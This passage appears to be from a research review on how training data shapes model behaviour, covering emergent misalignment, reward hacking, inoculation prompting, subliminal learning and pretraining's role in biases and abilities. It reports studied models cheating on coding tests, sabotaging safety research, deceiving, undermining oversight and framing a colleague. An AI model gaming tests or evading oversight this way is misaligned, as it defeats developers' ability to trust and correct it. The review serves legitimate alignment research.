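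OpenAI could begin with a much cheaper experiment, because it already has three of the models it would need. It could train a fourth on the documents that contain no choice, then repeat the post-training of all four with safety data included. If the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents now behaved differently as agents, the missing safety training would explain the earlier null result. If all three models with extra documents did equally well, and better than the one without, that would favour salience, though OpenAI would also need a model trained on unrelated text to rule out the effect of extra training. If the documents still made no difference, the remaining possible explanations would be their content and timing, and testing the timing would require pretraining new models from the start.

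## Why does training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

The documents in those experiments described how AIs behave, but a model's behaviour can also change broadly after training on examples of one kind of work that never mention AI. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant gave no warning. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

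### The same code with a different request

*Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. About 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated, open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. But Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the 20% figure comes from only eight questions, which the study's team picked after seeing the results because they brought out interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

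The experiment had two control datasets. In the first, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the misalignment.

The second control used the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. This control matters more because the code is identical. If flawed code damaged the model by itself, or through some association with criminal forums that carried over to other topics, both datasets should have had the same effect. The datasets differ in what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it, which is careless or malicious if it hides a flaw in a stranger's program but helpful if it supplies an example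 for a class.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and then asked the unrelated questions in a form that resembled the training requests, mentioning preparation for a class and including a note about legitimate purposes. Models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven seeds, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. So, at least in GPT-4.1, the legitimate reason did not entirely prevent training on the code from causing misbehaviour, some of which had become tied to prompts like those used in training.

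### A shift in character

The leading explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes one version, the persona selection model, in which training shifts the model towards the sort of assistant that would have produced the data.

Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of this. Let *M* be a malicious assistant and *H* a helpful one. After a training example with request *x* and answer *y*, the odds between them become

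new odds of *M* to *H* = old odds × *P*(*y* | *x*, *M*) / *P*(*y* | *x*, *H*)

Suppose a malicious assistant leaves a flaw in half of its programs and a helpful one in 5%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 10, so six raise them from one in a million to even. If the user asks for a flawed program, both assistants supply it, so the odds barely change. Gradient descent does not calculate these odds, but this calculation predicts the results of both controls under ordinary questions. It does not predict the 7.1%, because if the reason given fully explained the code, the model should behave well under teaching prompts too.

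The best evidence for this explanation comes from studying the models' internals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the effect extends well beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and personal finance. Every dataset of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. For example, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The matching datasets of good advice did not have this effect.

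They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, so that it would pick out features the model had formed during pretraining. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by adding it to the model's activations. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a feature they labelled "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

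Steering with a feature provides stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour followed. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice also referred in their written reasoning to characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona". Steering shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but fine-tuning may have made other important changes too. The feature's label is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate it.

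A simpler method, from Chen and colleagues, starts with a trait instead of a search. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't:

*v* = mean(*h* | trait present) − mean(*h* | trait absent)

where *h* is the activation at some layer. Adding *αv* to the activations strengthens the trait when *α* is positive and weakens it when *α* is negative. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a trait while a model runs.

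Other work supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something the model already had. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in models that had been fine-tuned separately, and could use a direction from one to suppress misbehaviour in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the same components of the network are responsible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the same case in its title, and points out that all four of Tice and colleagues' models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that started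 out best behaved. Removing text about AI from pretraining, or adding stories about good AIs, did not remove whatever the fine-tuning drew on, which makes sense if the character comes from text about people.

None of this explains why training shifts the model's whole character instead of just teaching it to write bad code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), summarising later work by Soligo's team, reports that the general solution reaches a lower training loss than the narrow one and is less affected by small disturbances of the network. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. One possible explanation is that becoming generally bad takes a smaller change to the weights.

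### Erosion, overtraining and artefacts

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that earlier post-training put in place. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). But when Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, supervised fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the safety-trained version. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, that the effect is only a loss of safety training. The model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, however, and fine-tuning could have eroded that.

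Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation is overtraining. They ran the largest replication so far, fine-tuning GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored each completion for alignment from 0 to 10. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so with both seeds. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version.

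| Open model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two of the twelve models showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three more moved in the same direction with both seeds but reached significance with only one. The other seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect. With only two seeds per model, the count depends heavily on where the threshold is set, so a count of two does not establish a failure to replicate. Larger models were more susceptible overall (a correlation of 0.67), but size does not explain all of the variation, since the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1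 changed less than the post-trained version of the same size.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints and found that misalignment appeared late. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 while remaining as well aligned as its control. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. The timing is a real and useful finding for anyone fine-tuning a model, but "overtraining" is an odd name for it, since each model went through the data only once. The model's predictions presumably kept improving after step 8, and that improvement may come from the shift in character. If so, the overtraining account describes when the change happens but doesn't explain why.

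The effect also depends heavily on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same benchmark. Misalignment appeared early, and stopping training soon enough to prevent it would have meant giving up more than a tenth of the performance on the task. Some of this misalignment is the trained behaviour itself, because reckless advice overlaps with the benchmark's questions about harm. Better evidence of spread is that 7 of the 12 models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Insecure code now seems to produce the effect only weakly. When Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on it, the average misalignment rate on their tests rose by only about 4 points.

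Other critics doubt the measurements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to restore alignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from the length of the responses. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's finding that a few hundred harmless examples restored GPT-4o's alignment, though nobody has shown that length was responsible there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers, and that a single rate can't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

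Given these criticisms, no particular percentage can be treated as a property of a model. But they don't account for the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code, since the same judge scored both, or for the effect of steering a single feature. The character account is still the best explanation of why the change is so broad, though it is much worse at predicting how large the change will be in a given model.

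### When models learn to cheat on tests

Betley's data were artificial, because developers don't deliberately train assistants on code with hidden security flaws. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad examples. When the reward for a coding task depends on passing tests, a model can sometimes earn it without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program before the tests run.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about possible hacks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked, taken from the company's own training of its Claude models. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), once the model had learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety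 research.

The study's most informative experiment changed only what the prompt said about cheating. When the prompt described the hacks as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but the misbehaviour did not spread. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, prompts that warned against hacking produced far more misalignment than prompts that encouraged it. This is the reinforcement learning equivalent of the teaching control. The cheating is the same in each case, but it is disobedience only when the prompt has warned against it. Anthropic says it now gives this kind of permission when training Claude.

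Outside researchers have reproduced this only in part. Jose and Stastny did so most clearly. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and trained control models on a version with the loopholes closed. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while the controls did not. Telling the model that hacking counted as aligned behaviour kept its misalignment close to the level of the controls. Each condition had five runs.

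Jose and Stastny also tested whether training a model on documents beforehand could give it the same protection. They used about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of hacking, defended that view in debate, and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. When documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. This would help explain why O'Brien and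 colleagues got such uneven results when they tried to inoculate models through documents.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found much less consistency. Their Olmo and GPT-OSS models (GPT-OSS is OpenAI's open model family) mostly learned to cheat, but broader misalignment varied with the model, the test and the random seed. In one test, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct. After training on documents about hacks and then on hackable tasks, one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did this 65% of the time, while a second run with a different seed did it 39% of the time. Averaged over all the tests, the same two runs scored 12.8% and 10.0%. Giving models permission to hack did not clearly reduce misalignment, and on two tests the models given permission had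 the highest rates.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov report that training models to cheat on programming tasks caused essentially no misalignment elsewhere. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of hackable tasks without telling the models about any of the hacks. Both models learned to cheat regularly, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Their misalignment rates on Anthropic's six tests were about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test even without the training.

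Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks without changing their character. One reason could be that their tasks required many different hacks. A model that repeats one or two tricks on every problem may learn something like "I am a cheat", while a model that needs a new trick each time just learns the tricks. Jose and Stastny's narrow set of problems fits this idea, but Golechha and colleagues also used only three hacks and got inconsistent results. Alternatively, the documents or hints in the other studies may have presented hacking to the model as a single, disreputable activity. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to encourage this reading by adding prompts that called hacking evil, which had no effect. But the test was fairly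 weak, because the model already cheated when they added the prompts and they trained it for only about 50 more steps.

OpenAI's result falls in between. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight, without making the model broadly malicious. Together, the studies show that learning to cheat can change a model's character but doesn't always. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post mentioned several unpublished attempts that failed to produce the effect, so published studies probably overstate how common it is.

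### Why permission works, and where it fails

Using permission this way is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) applied it to supervised fine-tuning. Every training example includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The developers then test the model without the instruction. In GPT-4.1-mini trained on insecure code, this reduced misalignment from about 20% to about 3%.

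The loss from next-token prediction explains much of this. Suppose a normal assistant gives a flawed line of code a probability of 0.001. Its loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, so training has a lot to change. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1. The model already predicts the data, so training puts little pressure on it to write flawed code unprompted. Consistent with this explanation, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, also 2025) found that the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it suppressed the trait afterwards.

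Chen and colleagues' persona vectors can be used the same way, without words. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes developers adding the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and removing it when the model is in use. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it.

Inoculation does not always teach the model that the behaviour was a special case. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about being malicious, then asked it the usual questions under other system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Misalignment returned even under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause it in the original model or in one trained on secure code. In another experiment, the training instruction was to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions.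 A model trained on its own answers showed misalignment only under that exact instruction, at a rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% under the same instruction for a model trained on another model's answers.

The same pattern appears without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal questioning, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. So even a small share of good examples was enough to confine the bad character to contexts like the bad examples. Fine-tuning therefore seems to select a character for each kind of context rather than one for the whole model, with boundaries that depend on which features separated the good examples from the bad.

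Inoculation can also keep a model from learning a trait that its developers want. *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes one such case. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating against Spanish changed how readily a model learned to write in capital letters, but they could not identify why.

### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike in the earlier cases, a reader would see nothing wrong with the training data. In one experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers alone. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with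 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Cloud's team called this effect subliminal learning, first reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

In the standard procedure, a program discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, so the word "owl" could not appear in the filtered data. Misalignment also passed from the teacher model to the student, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. One student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

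The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and usually failed when they came from different base models. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, any capable model should have been able to learn it. The signal therefore seems to depend on the student's weights as much as on the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why. Let *θ*₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher's weights be *θ*₀ + *εv*, where *v* is the change that gave it the trait and *ε* is small. For an input *x*, let *J*(*x*) be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight near *θ*₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *εJ*(*x*)*v*. If the student takes one small step, of size *η*, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

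Δ = *ηε* × mean of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*v*

Multiplying by *v* shows how far this step goes in the teacher's direction:

*v* · Δ = *ηε* × mean of |*J*(*x*)*v*|² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If imitating the teacher on numbers changes the student's weights at all, it moves them partly towards the weights that produce the preference for owls. When the two models start from different weights, the two *J* matrices in the calculation no longer match, so the result is no longer a square and the student could move towards the teacher or away from it.

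The theorem covers one small training step, and it guarantees the direction in which the student moves but not how far. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the main owl experiment was only instructed to love owls. The theorem therefore helps explain why the effect depends on a shared starting point, but it doesn't predict a jump from 12% to 60%.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenge how general the effect is. LoRA is a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ and trains a small addition to it:

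*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the addition, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and no preference transferred when they trained all the weights. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

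The effect also depended on the system prompt. This table shows how often students trained at rank 32 by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

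The preference is strong only when the test repeats a named identity from training. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA addition at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else, the preference mostly vanished. Training had apparently made that word a trigger for the student's preference, much as it had made code templates a trigger in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

The effect can fairly be called an "artifact" in the small open models, but that may not be true of GPT-4.1, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A result that holds only under LoRA still matters to the many developers who use it. The study shows that subliminal learning is an unreliable channel and that a large effect requires more than shared weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the student to move very little.

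Other researchers looked for the signal in individual tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, Zur and colleagues suggest that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one number also raises the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few places where teacher and student would predict different tokens. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, the preference no longer transferred.

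### What reading the data can't reveal

The experiments in this section show that training data can affect a model's behaviour without looking relevant to it. Researchers who trace behaviour to training data usually assume otherwise when they search for documents that mention a fact, or filter out texts in which an AI misbehaves. In the insecure-code experiments the content is visible but its effect depends on the surrounding request, and in the number experiments no reader could find the content. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same examples can also have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another, depending on what accompanies them.

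Engels and Nanda encountered the problem during ordinary model development at Google DeepMind. A version of Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning was confused about the date and tended to blackmail in a contrived test, among other unwanted traits. Removing training examples that showed such traits was often surprisingly ineffective. To find the cause, they fine-tuned Olmo on answers written by different teacher models. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts that mattered in an unexpected way. Deleting these prompts and their answers left the trait in place, but having a different model write the answers removed it.

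This shows that the source of an answer can matter separately from its topic. Subliminal learning could explain this, but it is only one of seven explanations that Engels and Nanda consider. Another is that some examples show a trait too mildly for a filter to notice. The answers may also reveal the teacher's general character through their style. Engels and Nanda have not yet identified which features of the answers carry the traits.

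In a training experiment, the choice of model to write the synthetic text can affect the result. If one set of documents comes from Claude and the comparison set comes from the web, the two differ in more than content. The simplest remedy is to have the same model write both sets, then repeat the experiment with a second, unrelated model as the writer. If the effect persists, the content probably caused it.

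## Does a behaviour come from pretraining or from later training?

Narrow fine-tuning seems to bring out characters that a model could already imitate, and text about AI in the pretraining data can still affect a model's answers after post-training. The obvious way to test how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining is to ask its base model the same questions. If only the assistant shows the behaviour, post-training presumably caused it.

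This test can miss a tendency that a base model has but doesn't show. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured belief bias in T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. On logically valid arguments, the base model scored −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 0.50. But the base model scored only 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. A model that can't yet answer questions will show little bias in its answers, whatever it learned from its training text.

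The other problem is that the two models usually get different prompts. Researchers give a base model plain text to continue, and they give an assistant a conversation in its chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. In Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), an Olmo 2 assistant with 1 billion parameters referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of its outputs with the template and 5.2% with plain text, compared with 1.8% for the base model. Using the template only for the assistant therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Giving both models plain text avoids this, but it tests the assistant in a format that its post-training never used.

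### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing fine-tuned models with each other. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. In one of these, the framing effect, someone might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

Each test compares answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides what share of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For most of the biases, the score is

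score = *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the answer to the neutral version, *a*₂ is the answer to the other, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias people usually show. If the model allocates 50% without the anchor and 70% with it, its score is 20/70, or about 0.29. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each.

The researchers used T5 and the 7-billion-parameter first version of Olmo. The instruction data for both models were public, and instruction tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. Belief bias, for example, had risen to 0.50 in T5 but fallen from 0.04 to −0.32 in Olmo.

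The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data three times, with a different random seed each time. Olmo's MMLU score was 45 or 46% every time, but its status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Most biases varied less, and averages over the three seeds correlated moderately with the original assistants' scores (0.49 for Olmo and 0.59 for T5). Still, anyone who fine-tunes a model once and measures one bias could easily mistake chance for an effect of the data.

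The next experiment, called cross-tuning, fine-tuned each base model on the other's instruction data. Olmo's data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Two base models, two datasets and three seeds gave twelve models. If biases come from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, models that share a base model should. The table gives average scores for four of the biases.

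| Bias | Olmo, Tulu-2 | Olmo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias and the framing effect varied with the base model, while loss aversion and negativity bias varied with the instruction data. But among 32 noisy biases, some such patterns will appear by chance. The loss aversion pattern may be one of them, since the original Olmo assistant was also tuned on Tulu-2 but showed almost no loss aversion (−0.02).

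To use all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They then grouped the models by base or by dataset and measured how well each grouping fitted. One measure is the silhouette score, which for a single model is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to the models in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other. The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The researchers repeated the analysis with 200 separate scores for each of 30 biases, one per scenario.

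| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| K-means algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

K-means clustering on the scenario scores, with no information about how the models were made, grouped them by base model with two exceptions. The pattern also appeared in six assistants that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, again with 7 billion parameters.

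Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. Pretraining does seem to matter more than instruction tuning in these models, but "main source" is too strong. The silhouette score for grouping the models by base is low, at 0.104. On average, models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base, and models tuned on different datasets were only 4% further apart than models tuned on the same one. Most of the distance between any two models had other causes, including the choice of seed.

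Comparing two families also cannot show that the pretraining text is responsible. Olmo and T5 also differ in architecture, objective and size, and any of these could give a base model its characteristic biases. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, which helps a little, but they are still only two families. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining one architecture on two different corpora and then cross-tuning the resulting models, which the researchers considered too expensive.

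The fine-tuning was also light, because the researchers saved computation by using LoRA and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5 had a status quo bias of 0.86, but the versions retrained on the smaller dataset averaged 0.19. More extensive instruction tuning can evidently change at least some biases a lot. The Llama 2 and Mistral assistants were fully fine-tuned and still grouped by base model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on LoRA. But the controlled experiment left out preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, which may affect biases differently.

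### A model with an elementary-school education

For abilities, the question is usually whether later training brings out an ability the model already has (elicitation) or gives it a new one (acquisition). This is hard to settle for a model pretrained on the web, because nobody knows everything in its training data. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on text containing almost nothing above the American fifth grade, which children finish at about age 11.

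The researchers started from a large collection of educational web pages. They first discarded pages where more than 5% of the words are typically learned after age 12. Grading all the pages against the American school curriculum with a language model would have cost about $46 million, so they had the model grade a sample and trained cheaper classifiers on its judgements. They also removed pages with algebraic notation and many pages with advanced terms. This left 88 billion tokens.

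The filter was strict enough to reject everything above fifth grade in a test set of graded school texts, along with about 65% of the material at or below that level. It let through 2.48% of 6,000 more advanced passages from another collection, and only three of those clearly contained concepts that were too advanced.

Li and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this text and, for each, a control model on the same amount of unfiltered text. The filtered model's answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat was that it "is a cat with two faces". The control's answer described a thought experiment by an Austrian physicist.

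The main test was a set of maths problems sorted by school grade. The researchers tried three ways of getting the 5-billion-parameter model, LittleLearner, to solve problems above fifth-grade level.

Larger models did better on elementary problems and somewhat better on problems from grades 6 and 7, many of which involve elementary arithmetic. On grade 8 problems, models of all three sizes scored near zero.

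After supervised fine-tuning on elementary material, LittleLearner was trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. One version was trained on elementary questions and another on questions from all grades. Both improved mainly on elementary problems, and adding the harder questions gave no extra benefit. The control improved much more on problems above fifth grade.

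Adding three worked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy on elementary problems from 34.0% to 36.8% but left it at about 6% on harder ones. Examples that gave only the answers lowered accuracy to 9.2% on the elementary problems and 0.2% on the harder ones, because the model copied their format and stopped showing its working.

Li and colleagues summarise their findings as "elicitation, not acquisition", and conclude that the pretraining text sets the upper limit on a model's abilities. This fairly describes the interventions they tried, but it is weaker as a claim about post-training in general, because LittleLearner had little chance to acquire anything new. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained no material above fifth grade, whereas the control's was unfiltered. During reinforcement learning, the researchers periodically restricted the practice questions to those that the model answered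 correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16. This is sensible, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer to a question is wrong, but it meant that LittleLearner got little practice on problems it could not do at all. If it had been trained on a few billion tokens of middle-school textbooks, it would very likely have learned some of the material.

The models' small size also limits the conclusion. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, even the unfiltered control got only 4.6% of the harder problems right, so models this small struggle with them whatever their training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from examples in the prompt may work better in much larger models. Besides removing topics, the filter favoured short passages with short sentences, even among elementary texts, and a model trained on little complex prose may be worse at long chains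 of reasoning. The wording of the test problems doesn't explain the gap, since the easy and hard ones were equally readable.

### Can reinforcement learning add an ability?

A common way to look for hidden abilities is to let the base model try many times. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

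If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and it will almost always solve it within 1,024. Reinforcement learning could make such a rare success routine without teaching the model anything new. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small maths model got 29 problems right only after reinforcement learning, but its base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

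LittleLearner did not have a hidden ability of this kind. Its results levelled off after about 100 attempts, and even with 1,024 it solved far fewer grade 8 problems than the control. (The paper gives the proportion as less than half in one place and about two-thirds in another.)

Experiments with artificial tasks show more clearly when reinforcement learning adds something, because the researchers write all the training data themselves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, the models succeeded more often at the first attempt, but pass@128 did not rise. GRPO training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which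 the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the base model had read about a second setting for the problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the simplest problems in that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to that setting. At 1%, the skill transferred, even to problems of 20 operations. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found no new abilities had mostly used standard maths and coding problems, which pretraining covers well.

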